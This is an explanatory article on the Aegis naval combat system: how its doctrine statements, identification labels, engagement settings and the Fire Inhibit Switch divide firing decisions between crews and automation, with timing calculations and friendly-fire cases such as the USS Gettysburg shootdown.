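# Aegis doctrine statements and the choice between manual and automatic engagement

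## From radar detection to missile launch on an Aegis ship

Aegis is a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers, displays, launchers and missiles so that its crew can find an attacker and shoot at it within seconds. The U.S. Navy first deployed it in 1983 and has updated it many times since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025), all American cruisers and destroyers have it except the three ships of the Zumwalt class. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway operate Aegis ships, are building them or plan to.

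Crews can write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that tell the computer how to treat objects that meet set conditions. In one of the system's four settings, the computer fires at such objects unless a person stops it, which is why Aegis often comes up in arguments about autonomous weapons. The Navy keeps its ships' rules secret, but the order of events from radar echo to missile launch is public, as is much of the information about who does what at each step.

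The Navy wanted Aegis because its older ships could not react fast enough. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the sea-based side of American missile defense, gave the history in 2021 in the *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a series run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Cold War danger was that Soviet warships and bombers would launch many anti-ship cruise missiles at a carrier and its escorts almost simultaneously. Studies and failed live firings, particularly in the 1960s, convinced the Navy that its weapons could not defend against such a raid. In January 1973 Wayne Meyer, the officer in charge of the program, listed reaction time among five design requirements, and Druggan traced the system's automation to that requirement.

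### What each part does

The radar is the AN/SPY-1 on most ships and the SPY-6 on the newest. It steers its beams electronically from flat, fixed antennas, so it can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists its capacity as more than 100 targets.

Radar data goes to Command and Decision, the computers and consoles at the center of the system. Command and Decision merges reports from the ship's sensors into one track for each object, a running record of its position, course, speed, altitude and identity. It also applies the doctrine statements and passes engagement orders to the weapons.

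Those orders go first to the weapons control system. An older Navy training text, *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, describes this system as scheduling, controlling and assessing engagements. It calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet the target.

The last step is fire control. Many of the ship's missiles cannot find the target by themselves in the final seconds of flight, so a separate radar dish, called an illuminator, points a narrow beam at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection. *Like a high beam in the dark* (Watermolen, 2025) quotes a Navy engineer who compares the main radar to ordinary headlights and this beam to the high beams. According to The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, cruisers have four illuminators and destroyers have three. The number of illuminators limits how many of these missiles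 can be in their final seconds of flight at once. The newer SM-6 missile has its own radar seeker and depends on the illuminators much less.

The details of any such description go out of date. Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, delivered a new software baseline in May 2026 and plans updates every six months (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

### The people in the combat information center

The crew follows tracks and controls weapons from the combat information center, a dim room of screens inside the ship. Between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch there at any time, according to Ziezulewicz's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (2025). Some monitor air tracks, and others monitor surface ships, submarines or electronic signals. Everyone wears a headset, typically with one voice circuit in each ear.

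The tactical action officer leads this team and fights the ship on the captain's behalf. In *This is the TAO…*, Okerman (2019) found that officers on the carrier John C. Stennis typically needed six to twelve months to reach this post from a more junior watch. The Stennis has the same watch position but a different combat system. The captain stays accountable for every weapon the ship fires, and Druggan was firm that nobody in the Navy may blame an algorithm for a mishap.

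Enlisted specialists called fire controlmen run and repair the equipment. Their job standard, the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (Aegis) (FCA)* (2025), includes tracking and engaging air contacts and configuring the system to the commanding officer's battle orders. The captain therefore relies on other people to enter decisions into the computer, and those people change often. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz it would be "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training through deployment.

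### Following one track

*Chapter 1 Introduction*, from an older Navy textbook that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, follows a single engagement through the whole sequence. The example is a useful baseline because it is not specific to Aegis and a person makes every important decision. The reader plays the tactical action officer of a cruiser at two in the morning, about 300 nautical miles off the coast of a hostile "Nation X".

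**Detection.** The ship's electronic warfare receiver picks up a radar signal, matches it against a stored library and displays a line of bearing, which is a direction without a distance. The long-range radar then finds a faint echo along that line. On an Aegis ship, the SPY radar searches and starts tracks automatically, but people enter the search parameters beforehand and adjust how the system filters clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from things like rain, waves or airborne sand. The former destroyer captain worried particularly about this step. He said sailors in the Red Sea drop false tracks so routinely that they could drop the track of a real missile.

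**Tracking.** The computer does nearly all the work of calculating the object's course, speed and altitude from repeated radar measurements. It must also predict the object's current position, because the symbol on the screen shows where the object was at the last echo. Some errors need a person to catch them. For example, when a drone and a friendly jet appear at the same bearing and range, the radar system or a sailor can "swap" the two tracks, attaching what they know about one aircraft to the other. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reported continuing hardware reliability and software stability concerns with both the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar in fiscal year 2025.

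The crew first tries to identify a detected aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly or civilian aircraft may have a transponder that is broken or switched off. Operators at Command and Decision manage these queries and can repeat them.

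They also reason from behavior. Druggan's example was that two aircraft flying close together, far from any airport, are probably not airliners. The former destroyer captain said that if an unknown track at 10,000 feet were heading toward the carrier at 340 knots, he would first think of a friendly F/A-18 and expect the ship's other systems to confirm it soon. He called this checking hard with a couple of aircraft in the air and "very, very hard" with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones. An identity can also come from outside the ship. Warships share tracks over a data link called Link 16, and he said another unit can force an identity onto a shared track even when somebody disagrees.

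**Threat evaluation.** In the textbook, the aircraft nears the range at which it could launch a missile, and its radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. Under the rules of engagement (the orders on when a ship may use force), the tactical action officer concludes that this shows hostile intent. A computer can measure speed, heading and distance and check them against conditions the crew has written, but it cannot measure intent. Either a person must infer intent at the time, or the crew must decide beforehand which measurements to use instead.

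Public accounts differ on whether operators or software assign weapons to targets. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes operators selecting the weapon while the weapons control system calculates timing and intercept points. Rich Calabrese, a Lockheed Martin director, told The War Zone that the software selects weapons and pairs them with targets. Both accounts can be right, because the division of labor depends on how the crew has set up the system. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, includes a function through which people enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

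In the textbook's account, the computer predicts an intercept point and the tactical action officer authorizes "batteries released". On an Aegis ship, a person can authorize each shot, or the crew can authorize fire in advance against a whole class of tracks. In either case, the watch team controls the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed hardware switch that can prevent a launch even if the software commands one.

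The SPY radar guides the missile through the middle of its flight, and an illuminator takes over near the end if the missile needs one. The ship then checks for signs of a kill. In the textbook, the radar tracks the aircraft as it falls into the sea, and the aircraft's transmitter goes quiet. Fire controlmen report the damage assessment. If the target is still coming and there is time, the ship can fire again.

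*Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains that the military calls such a sequence a kill chain because an interruption at any stage can break it. A sailor who doubts a contact's identity can interrupt the sequence at the identification stage if the system waits for the sailor.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" when the system cannot fire until that person approves the shot, and "on the loop" when the system will fire by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are busy with another track or undecided, the missile launches only if the operator is on the loop.

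Speakers sometimes confuse "in the loop" with "on the loop". Calabrese said there was "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and a moment later described operators in the loop who know what is happening and can veto it. He called this command by negation, which is what "on the loop" means. He also said that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the start, and that the choice depends on how far its crews trust it. A manufacturer has an interest in promoting automation, but for one kind of target the geometry supports his claim about time.

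### How long a crew has against a sea-skimming missile

A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until late. The distance from a height h to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius. With h in meters, that gives 4.12 × √h kilometers. Radar and missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first pick up the missile when the two meet:

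distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The heights and speeds in this example do not describe any particular ship or weapon. With the radar at 15 m and the missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 84 seconds. At 850 m/s, it takes about 30 seconds.

The flight of the ship's own missile takes up part of that time. Suppose the ship must hit the attacker at least 5 km away and its interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, so the interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there. The faster attacker reaches that point about 24 seconds after it crosses the horizon, which leaves the ship about 19 seconds for all the steps from the first echo to launch. Against the slower attacker, the ship has about 62 seconds. These figures assume that the radar detects the attacker the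 instant it appears and that the first shot hits.

Doubling the radar's height to 30 m adds less than 7 km of detection range, or under 8 seconds of warning against the faster missile. Weather can extend the range more. CIMSEC, a forum for writing on naval affairs, notes that in some conditions refracted radar energy travels far along the surface, letting a ship detect a sea-skimmer many tens of miles beyond the usual horizon.

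Nineteen seconds is not long enough to query an unknown track twice, check with another ship and consult the captain. To survive this attack, a crew has to settle most of its questions before the missile appears. An aircraft at 3,000 m, by contrast, comes over the same radar's horizon at about 240 km and, at 250 m/s, needs 16 minutes to reach the ship. Both tracks can be on the screen at once, and a crew that has set up its system for the missile still has to deal correctly with the aircraft.

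## How a doctrine statement is written, tested and applied

A doctrine statement pairs a set of conditions, such as a minimum speed, with an action for the computer to take when a track meets all of them. A crew can use one to decide months in advance how the ship will treat a sea-skimming missile. It is hard to write conditions that the computer can measure and that match the missile without also matching an aircraft.

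*Fire Control Systems*, part of an older Navy training manual, gives the basic public definition. Seven of the nine main elements of Aegis have sophisticated computer programs, and operators use doctrine statements to control the programs for three of them: the SPY radar, Command and Decision, and weapons control. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) has the fullest description of how crews use the statements. Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst who led the group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons, calls them "essentially programs or algorithms".

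Naval officers also use the word "doctrine" for the many publications that together explain how to fight the ship, as in *Fighting Doctrine*, a slide from a Navy surface warfare course. The baseline guidance in these publications is to fight offensively, take the tactical initiative and inform superiors of the results. An officer can interpret such guidance, but a doctrine statement has to be written in terms such as speeds, bearings and identity labels.

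### What the rules control

The public record supports three kinds of statement, for engagement, identification and radar control, though it covers them very unevenly.

Engagement statements define when the system should prepare or fire a weapon. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) described a version of Aegis that could not engage a track, or show it on the captain's display, unless the track was in Command and Decision's database. The computer therefore applies the statements to database entries, and it will apply them as written even if an entry has the wrong altitude or identity.

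Identification statements fill in one of those entries. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a network through which Aegis ships and others pool their radar measurements. Its identification doctrine uses a track's velocity, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF replies to identify it. One designated ship or aircraft can enter identification or engagement doctrine and send it to every other member, and they all apply it identically. A crew may therefore see an identity assigned by a rule that another crew entered.

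There is much less information about radar control. The training manual lists the SPY program among those that operators control with doctrine statements but gives no example. The network paper describes something similar without calling it doctrine. When another ship reports a track that the local radar does not hold, the combat system can automatically point the radar at the reported position if the track meets the ship's own threat criteria.

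### A printed example from a different system

No real Aegis doctrine statement is public. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives the closest published example, written for the Ship Self-Defense System, a combat system for aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Aegis may not use the same fields, but the example shows what such a rule can look like.

The doctrine statement in this example is a form with a column for each weapon. To trigger the short-range missile, a track must be in the air, come from radar and move at 500 knots or more. An identity of "unknown" is enough. The entry for invalid replies to an encrypted IFF query is one for the missile and zero for the ship's close-in gun, which presumably means that the missile needs a failed query and the gun does not. The missile and the gun both fire automatically, and the statement authorizes two missiles.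 Decoys are only semi-automatic. Operators can also enter limits on altitude and on how close the track's path will bring it to the ship, and they assign each statement to a sector around the ship.

One more field, "tactical response", sets how sure the system must be that the track is real. To allow for false tracks, the system gives every track a quality score:

score = log₁₀(average hours between false tracks of that quality)

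If a type of track turns out to be false once every 24 hours, its score starts at log₁₀(24), or 1.38. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. The designers set a tolerable error rate for each action. The system may wrongly recommend an engagement to a person once in x hours, wrongly fire the gun once in 10x hours and wrongly fire a missile once in 100x hours. The Navy keeps x secret, but because the score is a logarithm, an automatic missile shot needs a score two points higher than a recommendation does.

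Officers set these thresholds by choosing a word such as "Normal" or "Sensitive", which the software converts to a fixed value for that weapon. "Sensitive" gives a faster response but a somewhat higher chance of firing at nothing.

A high score does not protect a friendly jet, because the jet is also a real track. Prengaman and colleagues treated shots at friendly and allied forces as a separate, "very serious" problem that depends on identification.

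### Where the identity comes from

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) takes five identity labels from a system then in development for Aegis: "hostile", "unknown, assume enemy", "unknown, evaluated", "unknown, assume friend" and "friend". In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement.

A sailor can assign the label, another ship can send it, or an identification statement can set it. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the available evidence: IFF, intelligence reports, receivers that pick up the target's own radar, operational orders, and whether an aircraft obeys an order to maneuver. It also requires the manual to include a table of how long each method typically takes. Ordering an aircraft to maneuver and waiting to see whether it obeys is presumably one of the slower methods.

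These sources often disagree, and a rule has to cover every disagreement. Ralston gave an example with four sources: IFF, visual sighting, a sensor that recognizes aircraft types without the aircraft's cooperation, and a data network. IFF has two possible results and the others have three each, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. Even with only the labels "friend" and "hostile", there would be 2⁵⁴ possible rules, or about 18 quadrillion. People have usually handled this by writing the rule as a sentence. One of Ralston's examples permits engagement if either the visual sighting or the type-recognition sensor indicates hostile, and neither IFF nor the network indicates friend.

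A missing IFF reply may be only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In Ralston's invented sensor performance figures, friendly aircraft fail to reply 40% of the time, and hostile aircraft fail to produce a friendly reply 90% of the time. If 90 of every 100 aircraft in the area are friendly, then 36 friendly aircraft and 9 hostile ones are silent, so a silent aircraft is four times as likely to be friendly as hostile.

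Combining several sources helps a great deal. Suppose an aircraft gives no IFF reply, the type-recognition sensor indicates hostile, and neither the visual observer nor the network can identify it. On Ralston's figures, and assuming as he did that the sources err independently, a hostile aircraft is 40.5 times as likely as a friendly one to produce this combination. The worded rule permits a shot whether 90% or 99% of the traffic is friendly, but the aircraft is 82% likely to be hostile at the 90% level and 29% likely at the 99% level.

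Ralston's alternative was to rank all 54 combinations by that ratio and declare "hostile" only above a cutoff, which depends on the traffic and on the cost of each kind of error. In the two-label case the rule is:

declare hostile if P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | friend) > [P(friend) × cost of calling a friend hostile] / [P(hostile) × cost of calling a hostile friend]

If the two errors are treated as equally bad, the cutoff is 9 when 90% of aircraft are friendly and 99 when 99% are. The combination above, at 40.5, passes the first cutoff and fails the second. Most commanders would surely consider shooting down a friend the worse error, at least in peacetime. Somebody has to weigh the two errors in any case, and whoever writes a rule in words does so without recording the weights.

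The missile system itself may provide a further check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, describes an encrypted IFF query sent automatically before any missile shot. According to the post, the ship's missile system will not fire at a target that answers correctly. If that is right, the check protects friendly aircraft whose transponders work.

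### One invented statement and three tracks

The statement below and all its numbers are invented. It sets the system to fire two missiles under Auto-Special, the setting in which the system fires at matching tracks unless a person stops it. The incoming missile is the slower sea-skimmer from the horizon calculation, just after it appears. The airliner is cruising on a normal route. The friendly jet is returning to its carrier with a failed transponder.

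| Condition | Sea-skimming missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity is "hostile" | Depends on who or what sets it | Not met: "unknown, assume friend" | Depends on who or what sets it |
| Speed is at least 400 knots | Met: 580 | Met: 460 | Met: 420 |
| Altitude is 5,000 feet or less | Met: 16 | Not met: 35,000 | Met: 2,500 |
| Range is 15 nautical miles or less | Met: 13 | Met: 14 | Met: 12 |
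| Bearing is between 030° and 120° | Met: 075° | Met: 080° | Met: 090° |
| No valid reply to an encrypted IFF query | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Fires if labeled "hostile" | Does not fire | Fires if labeled "hostile" |

The missile and the jet produce the same results in every row except possibly the first, which is identity. The ship should fire at the missile but not at the jet, and the identity field is the only part of this statement that can distinguish them.

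If a sailor has to label the missile, that step must fit into the 62 seconds before the ship fires, or 19 seconds against the faster missile. A crew worried about this would probably add an identification statement. It might label as "hostile" any air track that is moving at 400 knots or more, closing on the ship, outside every airway and not replying to IFF. The missile would then get its label at once, and the ship would fire without anyone having judged that particular track, although people wrote both rules.

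The same pair of rules is dangerous for the jet. If the carrier's controllers have followed it since takeoff, their "friend" label reaches the ship, and the ship's rules keep that label, the ship holds fire. If the label gets lost, the identification statement labels the jet hostile because it is fast, closing, silent and outside the airways. The engagement statement then makes the ship fire. The dead transponder counts toward two of the six conditions, the hostile label and the last one in the table, so the conditions are not six separate checks. Friendly jets do get misidentified in practice, as the U.S. Navy found when it investigated the Gettysburg's shootdown of one in December 2024.

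The airliner has more protection here because the altitude limit stops the shot even if somebody mislabels the plane. The IFF condition does not protect it, since an airliner has a civilian transponder and cannot answer an encrypted military query. The airliner too would depend on its identity label alone if the statement were written against high-flying attackers and had no altitude limit.

The crew could lower the altitude limit to 100 feet, which would save the jet even if its label were wrong. But Prengaman and colleagues counted roughly 100 existing or projected variants of anti-ship cruise missile, and the approaches they listed include dives and stepped descents. A 100-foot limit would miss a diving missile for most of its approach. Alternatively, the identification statement could stop at "unknown, assume enemy" and leave the last step to a sailor. A person would then check the jet,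 but that would take seconds the ship may not have against the faster missile. The crew could also split the rule in two, with full automation below 100 feet and a human decision above it, which seems to be the kind of use the system's flexibility is meant for. Scharre gives an example in which one statement lets the system fire at cruise missiles by itself and another requires a person's decision for aircraft.

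### Who writes the statements

Scharre learned how crews write doctrine from Captain Pete Galluch, who then commanded the Aegis training center at Dahlgren, Virginia, and had earlier commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Months before a deployment, the ship convenes a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. The board considers the expected missions, intelligence assessments and the region, then recommends a set of statements for the captain to approve. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific might carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

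The board can consult a technical volume on what the combat system can and cannot do against each category of threat, in different weather and near different coastlines. The manual specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires this volume partly so that officers can use it to develop their ship's doctrine. The specification also bars the volume from recommending how to use the system in tactical situations, except where that is necessary to demonstrate its capabilities, so the crew has to turn the engineers' performance data into rules.

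Scharre sees this as the main difference between Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense system as it stood in 2003. Patriot operators could choose from a handful of modes, but other people had written the rules for those modes years earlier. An Aegis captain approves rules that the ship's own crew wrote for the coming deployment, so in Scharre's view the automation reflects the captain's intent.

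That seems right but incomplete. A captain who has argued over an altitude limit is likely to know what it will do. But intent gets into the computer only through fields like those in the table, and the captain of the invented ship did not intend to shoot at the jet. Scharre's account also rests largely on one experienced officer at the Navy's training center. It is good evidence of how the process is supposed to work, but it includes no figures on how often boards make mistakes or how much the statements vary from ship to ship.

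### When two statements match the same track

A crew usually has more than one statement and can activate them one at a time or in packages. Galluch told Scharre that his crews tested how their statements overlapped and what the combined effect would be.

In another invented example, a crew has a more cautious statement alongside the one in the table. Under it, the system prepares a firing solution for any air track within 20 nautical miles that is not a confirmed friend, then waits for a person to decide. The sea-skimming missile matches both statements. If the system gives priority to the more cautious one, it waits, perhaps for too long. If it gives priority to the more automated one, it fires. If the crew is wrong about the order of priority, the ship will behave quite differently from what they expect.

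Neither Scharre nor the training manual explains how Aegis settles such a conflict. The Navy must have an answer, and crews presumably learn it, but this is an important gap for outsiders trying to judge how predictable the system is. The number of combinations also grows quickly as statements are added. Ten statements make 45 pairs, and if the crew can switch each statement on or off separately, it could have any of 1,023 different sets active. Testing a few fixed packages is much more manageable than testing every possible set.

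Identification statements make the check even harder. An engagement statement for "hostile" tracks and another for "unknown" tracks do not overlap as written, but both can act on the same aircraft within a minute if an identification statement changes the aircraft's label in between.

### Testing the rules in the area of operations

When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew first tests the weapons doctrine against the actual environment. The sailors activate the statements while the Fire Inhibit Switch keeps the weapons from firing, and they look for anything that might cause the system to fire in peacetime. Scharre presents this as a routine step.

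Testing on arrival makes sense because sea and air conditions change what the radar detects. In a comparison of 20 Navy live-fire exercises published by CIMSEC, environmental conditions changed the range at which the SPY-1 radar began tracking a target by as much as a factor of three to four. A statement with a 15-mile range limit could work as planned in one place and leave very little time to act in another. Conditions also affect false tracks. Prengaman and colleagues reported that during sea trials of the Ship Self-Defense System, radar energy trapped near the surface returned echoes from several hundred miles away. These echoes appeared close to the ship and caused dense false alarms.

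A test with no false matches is only limited evidence that a rule is safe. If false matches occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rate × T), which falls to 5% when the rate is about 3/T. So a crew that watches for 72 hours and sees no false match can be 95% confident only that they happen less often than about once in 24 hours, and once in 24 hours would be far too often for a rule that fires missiles. To show with the same confidence that false matches happen less often than once in 100 days, the crew would have to watch for about 300 days without seeing one.

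Watching live traffic works best for finding common problems, such as a busy air route that crosses the sector or a patch of coast that produces false tracks. It is much less likely to catch the jet with a dead transponder and a lost label, because both faults have to occur while the crew is watching. Crews can put simulated tracks on their screens, and a careful board would simulate that case if someone thought of it.

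Much of this cannot be checked from public sources, because the Navy does not publish the list of conditions that an Aegis statement can contain, the values that ships use, or the test results. It let Scharre watch sailors work with doctrine at Dahlgren but not record the exact wording of their commands. His account is from 2018, and the software has changed since, so a current crew may have conditions and safeguards that Galluch's did not.

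## The four engagement settings, as demonstrated at Dahlgren

The action in an engagement statement can leave more or less of the shot to people. Aegis has four settings for this: Manual, Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special. Manual applies when no engagement statement is active, and the captain turns on the other settings by activating statements that use them. (Another published list of Aegis modes has different names, including "casualty".)

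The best public account of the settings in use comes from Scharre, who watched a crew demonstrate them at Dahlgren. Galluch, who ran the training center there, played a ship's commanding officer in its simulator. Qualified sailors sat at the same consoles they would use at sea and shot at simulated tracks. They fired once in each setting, then launched another missile in Auto-Special so they could destroy it in flight.

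### One shot in each setting

In Manual, people direct the whole engagement. A simulated track appeared on the screen, and Galluch ordered the crew to target it. Three sailors worked out a firing solution, the data the missile needs to reach its target, and each called out when finished with a step. Computers presumably still did most of the arithmetic. Galluch then told the tactical action officer to turn the Fire Inhibit Switch key to green and gave the order to fire. A sailor pressed the button and reported the missile away. The whole sequence took well under a minute by Scharre's watch.

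The tactical action officer turned the key back to red right after the launch. Galluch then had the crew activate a Semi-Auto statement and bring up a new track. Command and Decision generated part of the firing solution by itself, but a person still made the final decision to fire. The Semi-Auto shot took less than half as long as the Manual shot.

Auto SM automates more of the engagement, but a person must still take a positive action before the missile launches. "SM" presumably stands for Standard Missile, the family that includes the SM-2 and SM-6. Scharre reported only that the crew activated the statement, put up a track, turned the key to green and fired. He did not say how long this took or which tasks move from people to the computer between Semi-Auto and Auto SM. The division of tasks matters for judging how much the person contributes, because a sailor who only presses a button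 at the end may not have looked at the track for even the few seconds that helping to build the firing solution requires.

In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets the doctrine statement's conditions unless a person stops it. The crew activated the statement with the key still at red, so nothing could launch. When a track came up, Galluch ordered the key to green. Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats", perhaps three to five seconds, before a sailor announced that the missiles were away, though nobody had pressed a fire button.

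| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do | What stops the shot before launch | Time observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supports the crew's work | Target the track, work up the firing solution and press the button | Nobody acts, or the key is at red | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Decide to fire | Nobody decides to fire, or the key is at red | Less than half the Manual time |
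| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing | Nobody acts, or the key is at red | None given |
| Auto-Special | Targets the track and fires | Nothing, once the statement is active and the key is at green | A person intervenes, or the key is at red | A handful of heartbeats |

The times are rough and do not all measure the same interval. The Manual time seems to run from the order to target the track to launch. The Auto-Special time seems to start when the key turned green, with the track already on the screen.

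These times are still worth comparing with the horizon calculation for sea-skimming missiles, which gave a ship about 62 seconds to launch against the slower missile and 19 against the faster one. A 40-second Manual shot would leave 22 seconds against the slower missile but come 21 seconds too late against the faster one. A Semi-Auto shot of just under 20 seconds might or might not be in time against the faster missile. A five-second Auto-Special shot would leave about 14 seconds against it, provided that the key was already at green and the track already had the identity the statement required.

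### How the Fire Inhibit Switch works

The switch has a removable key and a light, and the tactical action officer operated it throughout the demonstration.

1. With no key in the switch, none of the ship's weapons can fire.
2. When the officer inserts the key, a red light comes on. The weapons still cannot fire.
3. When the officer turns the key to the right, the light changes to green and the weapons are live.
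4. When the officer turns the key back to red or takes it out, the weapons are disabled again.

Galluch told Scharre that with the key at red "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". The switch cuts off the electricity that ignites the rocket, and software cannot restore it. Command and Decision can still match a track to a statement and order a launch, but the missile stays in its cell, even if the crew wrote the statement badly, the track has the wrong identity or the program has an undiscovered fault.

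The key also affects whether the crew is in or on the loop under Auto-Special. The test, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) also uses, is what happens when the crew does nothing. With Auto-Special active and no action from the crew, the system launches if the key is at green but not if it is at red, whatever the doctrine statement permits.

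By that test, the Auto-Special shot at Dahlgren had a person in the loop until the last few seconds. The officer turned the key after the track appeared, so someone could have looked at the track and left the key unturned. Anyone describing an incident therefore needs to know the position of the key as well as the setting to tell how much control people had over the shot.

Turning the key is a much less selective decision than approving a shot, however, because the switch covers all the ship's weapons. Turning it to green amounts to approving an engagement for every matching track on the screen, whether there is one or ten. An officer who turns it to red to protect a friendly jet also prevents the ship from firing at the missile behind it.

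If the key is already at green when a mislabeled jet first matches an Auto-Special statement, someone must notice the match, doubt it and turn the key within about three to five seconds, the time the system needed at Dahlgren. An officer already worried about that jet might manage it, but one watching something else almost certainly would not.

A hardware switch also does not protect against people who sincerely believe they should fire. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes how sailors on an aircraft carrier without Aegis mistook a drill for a real attack in 1992. One of them asked whether it was real, and another operator replied, "Yes, this is real world." A sailor went to the launcher to set its switches to "arm" and its plugs to "operate". The tactical action officer then gave a firing order as part of the drill, and the crew launched two missiles. The launcher's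 safeguards worked as designed, but the people in charge of them misunderstood the situation.

Navy crews have other physical and procedural barriers to firing. *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, describes a state of readiness in which the crew has installed the firing devices and may set the fire control system to engage automatically. Even then, operators must take further steps before any weapon can fire. The slide does not mention Aegis or Auto-Special, so it is only general evidence that a Navy system set to "automatic" is not necessarily ready to launch.

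### Different settings for different tracks

Each of the four settings belongs to a doctrine statement, so a ship can use more than one setting at a time. In the mixed arrangement that Scharre described, aircraft come under Auto SM, and cruise missiles, which may give less warning, come under Auto-Special. Only the captain, or a tactical action officer with the captain's written authority, may activate the statements.

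Mixing the settings lets the crew treat targets differently, which the key alone cannot do. With the key at green, the system can fire at a sea-skimming missile without waiting for approval, but a person must still approve a shot at an aircraft. Splitting the earlier hypothetical rule at 100 feet would have this effect, so a person would decide whether to fire at the friendly jet even if it were labeled hostile.

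But this works only if the system sorts the tracks correctly. On the Gettysburg in December 2024, the crew had identified the returning jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The captain decided to fire. But if a ship had separate statements for aircraft and cruise missiles and relied on the crew's classification to tell them apart, a jet misidentified this way would fall under the cruise missile statement and lose the extra human decision when it most needed one. A rule that uses measured altitude would be less vulnerable to this mistake, though it would handle diving missiles more slowly.

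Mixed settings are also harder for operators to manage. If they do nothing, the ship holds fire on a track under Auto SM but shoots at a track under Auto-Special, and both tracks can be on the same screen. A sailor who wrongly believes that the system will wait for approval may spend the available seconds trying to identify the aircraft instead of stopping the shot. Scharre does not describe how the displays show which setting applies to which track. The demonstration involved only one track and one setting at a time, so it could not test whether sailors confuse them.

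### Destroying a missile after launch

For the last shot, the crew activated Auto-Special, turned the key to green and let the system fire. Galluch then ordered them to abort. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar picture. Scharre took this as evidence that people could reassert control even after an automatic launch.

There is some evidence that real missiles have destroyed themselves on command from the combat system. In June 2017 the destroyer John Paul Jones fired a new SM-3 interceptor at a ballistic missile target off Hawaii. The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Missile Defense Test Conducted* (2017) reported only that the ship had not achieved the planned intercept. Military Times' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* (2017) cited a source familiar with the test, who said that a sailor managing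 the data links had accidentally identified the target as friendly and the interceptor had destroyed itself as a result.

If that account is right, changing the target's label was enough to stop the interceptor without anyone pressing an abort button. This could save a friendly jet if somebody corrected its identity in time, but one wrong entry can also cancel the ship's defense against a real threat. The SM-3 is designed for use against ballistic missiles, and an SM-2 in flight toward an aircraft may not respond to a new label in the same way.

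An abort is useful only if the crew realizes its mistake before the missile arrives. In the earlier hypothetical example, the friendly jet is 12 nautical miles (22 km) away and approaching at 420 knots (216 m/s). An interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s would close the distance at 1,216 m/s and reach the jet in about 18 seconds. If the missile needs 3 seconds to destroy itself after the button press, the crew has 15 seconds to find out that the jet is friendly, tell the right person and press the button. If the jet were 5 km away, the crew would have about one second.

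The Gettysburg's crew took far longer to react than any of these figures allow. The cruiser fired two missiles at two Super Hornets within about a minute. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that reports of possible friendly fire then spread. According to the Navy's investigation, the battle watch captain went almost five minutes without giving an order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

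The second jet survived because the missile missed. Its crew watched the missile's motor burn out, felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind, and saw it hit the sea. Neither account mentions an attempt to destroy either missile in flight. The people in the Red Sea first had to realize that they had something to abort, which seems to be the hard part. The Dahlgren demonstration skipped that step because its crew had the order to abort ready before the missile left the launcher.

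### From the simulator to an attack

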